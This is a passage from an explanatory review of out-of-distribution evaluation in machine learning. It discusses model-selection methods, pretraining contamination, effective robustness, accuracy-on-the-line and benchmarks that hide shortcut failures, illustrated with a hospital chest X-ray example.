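| Selection method | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best algorithm, average | ERM on Colored MNIST | Invariant risk minimization on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
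| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three methods. Their ERM also beat the best published results they found on four datasets, scoring 67.5% against 65.5% on OfficeHome, for example. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that competing algorithms might gain from the same changes. The result shows that many earlier comparisons used a weak baseline, but whether specialized algorithms can work is still an open question.

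The Colored MNIST columns show how much the selection method can matter. Invariant risk minimization was 12 points better than ERM under oracle selection but no better under training-domain validation. Readers need to know the selection method to interpret a result such as the large gain Ye and colleagues found for this algorithm on this dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its hyperparameters and label oracle results as such.

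Later work has partly revised the finding about ERM. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared ten algorithms on five datasets from three pretrained starting points. SWAD, which looks for solutions where small changes in the parameters hardly affect the loss, came first each time and beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points. ERM ranked fifth or sixth of the ten, so it is still a strong baseline.

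Training-domain validation fails more seriously when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. For example, a corner marker might agree with the diagnosis on 98% of the validation X-rays. A model that relies on the marker might be right on 99% of the X-rays where the marker agrees and 30% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 97.6%. It would be selected over a model that uses the lungs and is right 94% of the time. At a hospital where the marker agrees with the diagnosis only half the time, the selected model would score 64.5% and the rejected one 94%. The five cohorts of Zech and colleagues followed this pattern.

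An evaluator could instead choose the model that does best on its worst group. But if the hospital has 500 validation X-rays, only 10 of them contradict the marker, so each one changes the accuracy on that group by 10 points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting shortcuts when data is limited and both the training and validation sets contain a strong shortcut. They found that having so few minority-group examples made both model selection and hyperparameter tuning unreliable. Earlier evaluations often used validation sets with plenty of these examples, which made the methods look more practical than they are.

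Many of the methods also require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. An automated tool for finding these images struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. The most consistent method in the comparison was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label.

A better selection rule would come close to oracle selection without using labels from the test domain. In DomainBed this would add about two points to ERM's average, nearly all of it from Colored MNIST and the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita. To show that a rule works, researchers would have to fix it in advance and test it on datasets they had not used to design it.

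### How pretraining makes a test domain familiar

Researchers usually build an image classifier by fine-tuning a network that was pretrained on a large general collection of images. If they fine-tune it only on photographs of dogs and horses, sketches of these animals are new relative to the fine-tuning data. But if the pretraining collection included captioned sketches of dogs and horses, the network has already learned what they look like, so the sketches are not a new domain for it.

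Yu and colleagues looked for this kind of leak in the usual starting point for domain generalization, a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains about 1.3 million labelled images, mostly photographs. They compared fine-tuning, which updates the whole network on the training domains, with linear probing, which updates only the last layer and so relies more on pretraining. If accuracy in the test domain came mainly from the training domains, fine-tuning should do better. On OfficeHome, fine-tuning was less accurate than linear probing (65.5% against 67.9%). On the sketches in PACS, which look little like ImageNet, fine-tuning was far more accurate (77.1% against 45.9%).

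To measure how closely each domain resembles ImageNet, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes two sets of images through a network and compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Linear probing mostly did better on domains closer to ImageNet. Its accuracy was 5% higher than fine-tuning's on the real photographs in OfficeHome (FID 57) and 40% lower on the PACS sketches (FID 210), both in relative terms. This fits the leakage explanation, although fine-tuning could also produce part of the pattern by damaging useful pretrained features.

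Yu and colleagues propose two main changes to DomainBed's protocol. The first is to start from either random weights or self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels. The second is to test each trained model on several new domains, because it is harder to tune settings secretly to several domains than to one. When Yu and colleagues chose settings for one test domain at a time, oracle selection had a small advantage of at most 1.3 points. That advantage shrank by 35% to 79% when they chose settings for three test domains together.

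The algorithms' rankings changed under the new protocol, with the same ResNet-50 architecture. RSC rose from seventh to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. RSC's rise reflects a real difference in scores, from 0.6 points below ERM to 2.2 above it. Fishr's fall is less meaningful because it ended only 0.3 points below ERM.

Training from random weights is the cleanest comparison, but only two of the datasets were large enough for it. The resulting ranking of the algorithms had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking from supervised pretraining, and 0.58 and 0.60 with the two rankings from self-supervised pretraining. With ten algorithms, a rank correlation must be about 0.65 or higher to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these results only weakly support the new protocol.

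The protocol takes less compute than DomainBed's, with 12 trained networks per algorithm and test setting instead of 60. Part of the reduction comes from running the hyperparameter search once instead of three times, so the reported uncertainty excludes variation between searches. A more important drawback is that the tested models are weaker than those people would use. ERM's accuracy on OfficeHome fell from 66.5% to 57.3% when the ResNet-50 had self-supervised pretraining. The protocol is therefore suitable for comparing algorithms, but a hospital should test the model it intends to install. Self-supervised pretraining still uses the ImageNet images, so it removes only the leak from their labels.

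### Removing a domain from web-scale data

The problem is worse for models pretrained on images from the web, which include almost every common style. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, does much better on sketches and paintings than earlier models trained on ImageNet. Many researchers took this as evidence that CLIP generalizes well to new domains.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested that interpretation in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They distinguish sample contamination, where the training data contain copies or near-copies of test images, from domain contamination, where the training data contain other images in the same style. An earlier study had removed images very similar to the test images and found that CLIP still did well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the images left in that training set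 were renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art.

To remove the whole domain, they labelled 19,000 random images from a deduplicated web collection of 200 million and trained classifiers to recognize photographs and renditions. They kept only images the classifiers could identify with 98% precision, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, since several of the usual rendition sets contain photographs.

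On most of the cleaned rendition sets, CLIP models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate as models trained on random web samples of the same size. On photographs, they were about equally accurate or slightly better. These ratios hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. The natural-image models' accuracy on renditions may even be slightly inflated, because at 98% precision, more than a million of the 57 million "natural" images could be something else.

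Another approach is to leave the training data alone and create test images unlikely to be in it. ImageNet-C, a standard robustness benchmark, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images with similar distortions in LAION-400M, a web collection of 400 million captioned images. So they designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with image patches, or changing its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 photographs in 16 classes, producing about 131,000 test images.

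Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from the web data than ImageNet-C is. They could find web images resembling the ImageNet-C distortions, the FID from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, and the 58 vision models they tested did worse on LAION-C overall. The lower accuracy is weak evidence of novelty because it was partly built in. They had tuned the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a standard model could only guess. Unfamiliar distortions can also be easy; for example, one large model scored 88.2% on the checkerboard images without training on them.

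They also checked that the distorted images contain enough information to be classified. Fine-tuning the same model on 336,000 distorted images raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with patches. In a laboratory experiment with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. This suggests progress on unexpected images, but hospital images are unlikely to look anything like mosaics, and a hospital's new scanners may cause different problems.

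### When nobody outside the developer knows the training data

Developers of most large language and vision-language models do not publish their training data, so evaluators can't search or filter it. Researchers therefore use substitutes to decide which test data are OOD.

The simplest way to keep test data out of training is to collect new data or use data from after the model's training cutoff. This prevents sample contamination if the cutoff date is correct and the new material does not repeat older material, but it does not prevent domain contamination. Questions from last month's mathematics competition are new, but most are probably of the same kinds as in earlier years. If accuracy falls, the questions may just be harder, and an evaluator who looks only at accuracy could mistake this for a distribution shift.

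*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained on a benchmark's training questions with models trained on its test questions. With reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct final answers, the choice of questions can make surprisingly little difference to the test score. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.0% on the test questions either way. When the same model learned to imitate written solutions instead, it scored 42.0% after training on the training questions and 64.2% after training on the test questions.

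Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks can no longer distinguish generalization from fitting familiar patterns. But RL would also produce equal scores if it taught skills that transfer fully to new questions of the same kind. Either way, evaluators need different kinds of questions to find where those skills stop working.

To find such questions, Chen and colleagues measured distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. They pooled 44,785 problems, grouped them into clusters, and used the 2,000 nearest the centre of one cluster for RL training. They sorted the remaining problems into five bins by distance from this training set and drew 80 test problems from each bin. The table shows how much training changed accuracy.

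| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The gains turn into losses in both models, and the steady trend is more convincing than any single value. Each bin has 80 problems, so the losses in the last column amount to two or three of them.

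This method works only if distance in the embedding space reflects the differences that matter to the model. Two problems that need the same algebra may be far apart because one is about trains and the other about chemicals, and the evaluator would wrongly call the second one OOD. Adding the word "not" can change the answer to a problem while hardly changing its embedding. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another embedding model could draw different boundaries. The method also measures distance only from the 2,000 RL problems, so the model may have learned from many "distant" problems during pretraining.

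A third substitute is to let other models pick out the OOD data. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for vision-language models, using photographs from two general and two driving datasets. For each object labelled in an image, they had CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, score how well the image matched the object's name. An image-name pair counts as OOD for a scoring model if its score is below a threshold or if another category scores higher. Pairs that both models flag are "hard", and pairs that only one flags are "simple". After checking samples by hand, they had about 40,000 pairs.

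They then asked ten vision-language models whether each image contained the object. Most were 20–30% less accurate on the hard pairs than on in-distribution pairs, and GPT-4o was 26% less accurate. Most of the loss came from missed objects, which would be a serious problem in a self-driving car.

Lin and colleagues justify the scores with a theoretical result. For a model trained to match images and captions, the ideal score for image x and category c is

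f(x, c) = τ · log[p(x, c) / (p(x)p(c))] + b(x)

where τ is a constant and the logarithm measures how strongly the image and category are associated. The term b(x) depends only on the image, so the formula supports comparing categories within an image. It gives less support to a single threshold for all images, since b(x) can differ between them. The ranking rule has another problem. Only one category in an image can have the highest score, so in a photograph of a car, a bus and a pedestrian, at least two of the three correct labels would count as OOD as the rule is written.

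The selected pairs are therefore better described as hard to recognize than as OOD. Small, half-hidden cars are common in street photographs, and a model may have trained on millions of them. For open models, Lin and colleagues estimated how many such pairs also occurred in the training data, and judged the overlap negligible for 49 of 50 models. This estimate covers copies of the pairs but not similar images, which may still have been common. For closed models, they took the fall in accuracy itself as evidence that the pairs were OOD, so low accuracy on familiar but difficult images would also have counted as evidence.

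Researchers could test these substitutes on models whose training data are known. For the CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only on natural images, renditions are OOD by construction. A good substitute should flag most renditions for these models and pass most photographs, including difficult ones. It should not flag renditions for models whose training data included them. A substitute that produced the same results for both kinds of model would be measuring difficulty or appearance, so it would be unreliable for a closed model.

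### Evaluating the training data

All of these methods treat training data as a source of contamination. Under the proposal to evaluate training data, researchers instead study the data itself by holding the model fixed, varying what it learns from, and measuring OOD accuracy.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran such an experiment with CLIP. They trained the same architecture (ViT-B/32) from scratch, for 32 passes through the data, on each of four sets of about 57 million images. The first set contained only natural images. They made two others by replacing 13 million or 16 million of these with renditions, and the fourth was a random sample of the web collection. They tested each model on five cleaned sets of natural images and seven cleaned sets of renditions. The table gives the average accuracies.

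| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| 57 million random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Replacing another 3 million added only 1.3 points. Because the training set stayed the same size, the gain must have come from its content.

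In a related experiment, they started with a fixed number of natural images and added renditions. Models that started with a larger number of natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Training on natural images therefore improves accuracy on renditions, though much less efficiently than training on renditions does.

These results suggest that a modest number of X-rays from a new type of hospital may help the supplier more than a much larger number from the old type. However, renditions are no longer OOD once they are in the training data, so the experiment shows only the benefit of including a domain in training. That is useful if the supplier knows where it will sell the system. If it doesn't, it needs to know which training data help in hospitals that are missing from every version of the training set.

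Chen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this type with language models. They trained separate copies of the same model, each on one of five difficulty levels of MATH problems, and those trained on the harder levels had the best average accuracy on a balanced test. But they chose the final version of each model by its accuracy on that same test, which is oracle selection. The advantage of harder problems may be real, but it needs to be confirmed on questions that were not used to choose the models.

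A method for evaluating training data would be most useful if it could predict the result before anyone trains a model. For example, a supplier might choose between buying 1,000 X-rays from a new city, from bedridden patients in Beijing, or from portable scanners in Shanghai. Researchers could use the method to rank these options, then train the same network with each and test it at several hospitals that contributed no data. They would need to repeat the training with different random seeds, since the differences could be small. The method would be ready for use if its rankings held for new hospitals and other network architectures, and if they led to better choices than buying the X-rays that look least like the existing ones.

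## Interpreting scores on shifted data

The results of a clean test on well-chosen data can still be misread. Suppose one pneumonia system correctly classifies 68% of the X-rays from Guangzhou and another 52%. The first might be unusually good at handling the change of hospital, or it might just be more accurate everywhere. If both rely on a shortcut that also works in Guangzhou, neither score will reveal it.

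### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured how closely OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy in *Accuracy on the Line*. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, varying the architecture, amount of training data, random seed and optimization method. They tested every model on held-out data from both datasets and plotted one accuracy against the other. The experiments covered more than 3,000 models and 100,000 evaluations.

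For many pairs, the points fell almost exactly on a line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, collected by repeating the original procedure | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CINIC-10, with the same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
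| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as modern neural networks. Longer training, more data of the same kind and different hyperparameters moved a model along the line but not off it.

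Theory had not predicted anything so regular. The standard guarantee only bounds the difference between a model's two accuracies by a distance d between the distributions:

|acc_ID(f) − acc_OOD(f)| ≤ d

If d is 0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy could score anywhere from 60% to 100% on the shifted data. Accuracy does vary this widely on some datasets. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% (random guessing) to 95% on slides from the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

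### Accuracy beyond what the line predicts

If most models follow a line, an evaluator can ask how far a particular model is above it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this distance effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

The baseline β(x) is the OOD accuracy that ordinary models with ID accuracy x reach. Suppose the baseline for pneumonia systems is β(x) = 0.8x − 4, in percentage points.

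| System | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap | OOD accuracy predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 52 | 18 | 52 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 65 | 15 | 60 | +5 |

B has a smaller gap than A, but only because it is a weaker classifier on the original data. Both are exactly as accurate in Guangzhou as their ID accuracy predicts. C is 5 points more accurate than predicted, so something about its design or training may help specifically with the shift. A is still the best choice for Guangzhou, with 68% accuracy. A supplier would study C to learn what caused the extra 5 points and whether the same change would improve A.

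Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. If a new training method left A with 70% ID accuracy and 57% OOD accuracy, its effective robustness would be +5 points, but it would misread 11 more of every hundred X-rays from Guangzhou. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes. They found that the two measures gave conflicting results for models trained on images altered to fool them. On a test of small changes between video frames, these models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for one common architecture.

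Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most methods designed to increase robustness helped little or not at all on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of these shifts, though not in every case. Among the more accurate models, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and one trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A third, trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, lost 0.2.

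The straight line in the example is a simplification. It predicts a negative OOD accuracy for a system with 4% ID accuracy, and only 76% for a system with perfect ID accuracy. Published fits avoid this by first transforming both accuracies with the logit, ln(x/(1−x)), or the similar probit, Φ⁻¹(x), which stretch the ends of the scale. A logit line through A and B predicts 58.6% for C instead of 60%, so C's effective robustness becomes 6.4 points. The choice of line matters more for very accurate models. At 99% ID accuracy, the straight line predicts 75.2% OOD accuracy and the logit line predicts 87.6%.

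A single line relating standard accuracy to accuracy on shifted data does not suit every test set. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. Models weaker than that network score near chance on these photographs, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger ones. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted two lines, one for each group. With a single line, some models would have appeared robust only because of how the images were selected.

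### Comparing models with different training data

Effective robustness assumes that the ID test set is in-distribution for every model. Suppose a second supplier trained its system on X-rays from Shenzhen, but the evaluator uses X-rays from Beijing as the ID test set. The system scores 70% in Beijing and 65% in Guangzhou, where the line predicts 52%, so it seems to have 13 points of effective robustness. But it scores 88% on X-rays from Shenzhen. If the same line applied to that score, it would predict 66.4% for Guangzhou, which is 1.4 points higher than the system's actual score there.

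*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that the choice of in-distribution (ID) test set can reverse which models appear more robust. It compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the web, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the ID test set was ImageNet, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was held-out YFCC images.

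Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from accuracy on two ID test sets, one for each source of training data:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are the two ID accuracies, expit is the inverse of the logit, and the weights come from a regression over many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two sources. In one comparison of 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, the average prediction error on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10 fell from 2.2 points to 1.0, and the apparent advantage of the ImageNet models fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. Shi and colleagues also report that CLIP's effective robustness is much smaller under this measure.

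The result changes how we explain CLIP's scores but leaves the scores unchanged. A hospital that needs a model for unfamiliar images may still benefit from one with broader training data, even if that model's effective robustness is zero. The method requires an ID test set for each source of training data, which outsiders cannot build if the training data are secret. With each additional source, more models are needed to fit the baseline.

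### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues chose a limited number of dataset pairs. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) examined 172 pairs drawn from 36 image datasets, using more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks, all pretrained on ImageNet. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a clear line on only some of the pairs. On others, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, nearly all the networks had similar, often almost perfect, ID accuracy but widely different OOD accuracy. On a third group, OOD accuracy was close to zero whatever the ID accuracy. The remaining pairs showed no clear trend.

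One study found that out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy never fell systematically as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose, and concluded that maximizing ID accuracy is still a good strategy. ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure available from a single dataset, but accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted it even better. A supplier that trained a model on data from Beijing and plans to deploy it in Guangzhou would therefore learn more from a test in a third city than from a larger test in Beijing.

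*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports that OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose on several real datasets. In such cases, developers must give up some ID accuracy to get the best OOD accuracy, and selecting models by ID accuracy will discard the ones that do best OOD. This result is compatible with studies that found no such trend, because the trend depends on which models are in the plot. Ordinary fine-tuning with different settings may produce many models that use the same features to a similar degree, and a trade-off becomes visible only if some of the models use different features.

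Noisy labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut for the label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorized every training label, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Without the noise, the correlation was positive, so the shortcut alone did not reverse the trend. The correlation was also positive, though weaker, among networks trained on noisy labels but stopped before memorizing them. Results on Colored MNIST were similar, and the trend reversed only at the higher noise levels. Noise without the shortcut was apparently not enough to reverse it.

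Their explanation is that a model can memorize a wrong label only by using features irrelevant to the task. Each of these features gets a small weight, and a shift that moves many of them in an unlucky direction can overwhelm the real signal. For a linear classifier that uses k irrelevant features, Sanyal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a previously correct example becomes wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

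Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

The weights on the irrelevant features have sizes between τ and M, γ measures how strongly the average shift opposes those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the largest margin by which the classifier was right before the shift. With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, the probability of error is at least 34% with 30 irrelevant features and at least 89% with 50. More training data can increase the error because, at a fixed noise rate, it contains more wrong labels for the classifier to memorize.

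A noise level of 0.5 is extreme, but labels that software extracts from radiologists' reports, like those of Zech and colleagues, are also far from perfect. An evaluator who knows that a model memorized such labels should not assume that its ID accuracy predicts its accuracy on data from Guangzhou.

### Whether a benchmark can expose a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these benchmarks never subject a model to a shift that makes its shortcuts harmful. They call such a benchmark misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts, although it may be good for other purposes. The positive correlation between models' ID and OOD accuracy has encouraged the view that shortcuts do little harm in practice, since a harmful shortcut should raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. If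 Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right, the correlation may instead reflect which shifts the benchmarks include.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) gives a condition for a valid test. The correlation between the shortcut and the label must reverse in the test data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

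A simplified case shows why. Suppose half the patients have pneumonia, and a network extracts two numbers from each X-ray, one from the lungs and one from a corner marker. Both numbers average +1 for patients with pneumonia and −1 for the rest, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. A model that uses only the lung number has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%. The best in-distribution model adds the two numbers and has an accuracy of Φ(√2), or 92.1%. At a new hospital, the lung number behaves the same way, but the marker number averages +r and −r instead of +1 and −1. The model that uses both numbers has an accuracy of Φ((1 + r)/√2) there.

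| Marker strength r at the new hospital | Model using lungs and marker | Model using lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 (uninformative) | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

At r = 0.7, the shift is real and the model that uses the marker loses 3.6 points. A benchmark designer who looks only for a drop in accuracy, as *Wilds* does when choosing datasets, would accept this test. But that model still scores more than 4 points higher than the one that ignores the marker. The test favors the shortcut unless the marker's strength is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

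Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the positive images contained a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it, and the model learned to rely on the tube. Testing the model on data from a new hospital would not expose this problem if that hospital also tended to take X-rays after treatment. A valid test needs many patients whose collapsed lung has not been treated yet, who are also the patients for whom a missed diagnosis matters most.

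Salaudeen and colleagues audited image datasets from DomainBed and Wilds and found that many show accuracy on the line and so fail the condition. Colored MNIST, with its reversed colours, meets it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard algorithms were accurate in the two domains where colour predicted the label in the usual direction and did badly in the reversed one. Adding another training domain with the usual direction did not help much, but adding one with the reversed direction brought accuracy in the worst domain much closer to the rest. A test's validity therefore depends on both the training domains and the test domain.

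Few natural datasets pass. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests finding more by looking for events that disturb the usual correlations, such as a pandemic. COVID-19 changed who came to hospital and why they had an X-ray, so a feature that had long predicted pneumonia may have stopped doing so. Datasets from such periods can test whether a model relies on shortcuts that nobody has listed, though the event probably also changed which diseases patients had and how the X-rays were labelled.

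A rising line is good evidence that a benchmark is misspecified only if the models differ in how much they use the shortcut. Suppose a better network has a lung signal twice as strong, averaging +2 and −2. Using both features in the best ID proportions, it scores 98.7% on ID data and 96.3% where the marker is uninformative, compared with 92.1% and 76.0% for the original network. A plot of many such networks would rise, even though each would do better at the new hospital by ignoring the marker (97.7% for the better network and 84.1% for the original).

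The absence of a linear trend also proves little on its own. The scatter on Camelyon17 could come from shortcuts or from other features that ID data do not constrain. To test for a particular shortcut, an evaluator should measure how strongly it predicts the label in the training and test data instead of relying on the shape of the plot.

### Failures hidden in the average

A benchmark can also contain a valid test for shortcuts within a larger set of ordinary images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such tests with OODSelect, a method that searches an OOD dataset for a subset on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse.

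The search starts with a large and varied set of models, between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset. All of them train on the same ID data, but they differ in architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters. Salaudeen and colleagues record each model's ID accuracy and build a table Z, in which Z_ij is 1 if model i classifies OOD example j correctly and 0 otherwise. A vector s marks which examples are in the subset, so each model's accuracy on the subset is the average of its entries in Z for those examples. They then choose s to minimize

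corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s)) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)²

where corr is the Pearson correlation across models, after a probit transformation of the accuracies, and S is the desired number of examples. The second term penalizes subsets of the wrong size. Trying every subset is impossible, so the method lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and improves the vector by gradient descent. It has no access to the content of the images or to any description of them.

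The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Full OOD set | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects from several photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
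| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (testing on sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-ray task was to decide whether an image shows any abnormal finding. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full set but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. For overall OOD accuracy to rise with ID accuracy, accuracy on the other 16,433 images must rise more than three times as fast as accuracy on the subset falls. On PACS, by contrast, the method found only a small subset with a negative correlation, about −0.33, compared with 0.81 on the full set.

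A subset chosen to reverse the correlation could do so by chance, because a search through tens of thousands of images could pick those that weak models happened to get right and strong models happened to get wrong. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues use separate groups of models to select the subset, tune the method and measure the final correlation. Lucky guesses by one group of models would not recur in another, so the reversal on new models is evidence of a real pattern.

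New models could still share the quirks of the old ones if both groups contain, for example, slightly different ResNets. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with no architecture family in both groups. The negative correlation on the chest X-rays weakened but did not disappear. A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models, gave the same overall result.

The subsets were also compared with simpler selections of the same sizes. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set, so reducing the number of images does not cause the reversal. The images that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, so the method does not just select hard images. Selecting the images farthest from the training data in CLIP's embedding space usually left the correlation positive. This last result counts against using embedding distance to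 choose OOD data for shortcut tests, since the harm from a shortcut depends on how features relate to the label, not on how unusual an image looks.

These controls answer the objection about chance, but they do not prove that shortcuts are the cause. If radiologists at the new hospital labelled some borderline images differently, a model that had learned the original hospitals' standard more exactly would make more "errors" on them, which would also produce an inverse correlation that recurs in new models. Mislabelled test images have the same effect if weak models sometimes match the wrong label by accident. The near-zero correlation among the most misclassified images makes simple label noise less likely to be the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out a difference in labelling standards.

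The descriptions of the selected images are suggestive at best. In the chest X-rays, the proportion without any finding was almost the same in the selected and full sets (39% and 38%), while the proportion in a category called "Pleural Other" rose from 61% to 68%. There were also differences in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. For the natural images, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what distinguished the subsets, and got answers such as frost and motion blur, but they did not find the descriptions consistent. (The next step for an evaluator would be one of the methods for finding weak groups by their attributes.)

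A correlation of −0.60 gives the direction of the trend but not its size. As models improve on ID data, accuracy on the subset could fall from 80% to 60% or from 80% to 79%, and only the larger fall would affect a hospital's choice of system. The controls also test the subset on held-out models but not on held-out images. To confirm that a subset reflects a lasting weakness, researchers would need to turn it into a rule, such as "patients with pleural disease", and show the same inverse trend on new X-rays that fit the rule.

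Wenzel and colleagues found no falling trend, which may mean either that a shortcut that helps on average across a new domain is harmless there, or that it harms some patients in ways the average doesn't show. The first explanation may be adequate for a supplier comparing general methods, but a hospital is responsible for each group of patients, so it needs at least to check for such harm.

### Checking OOD datasets against known shortcuts

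When researchers already know which shortcuts models use, they can check directly whether an OOD score reflects those shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) did this for question answering, in which a model must find the answer to a question in a given passage. They used five of the most downloaded models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset, and trained several more themselves.

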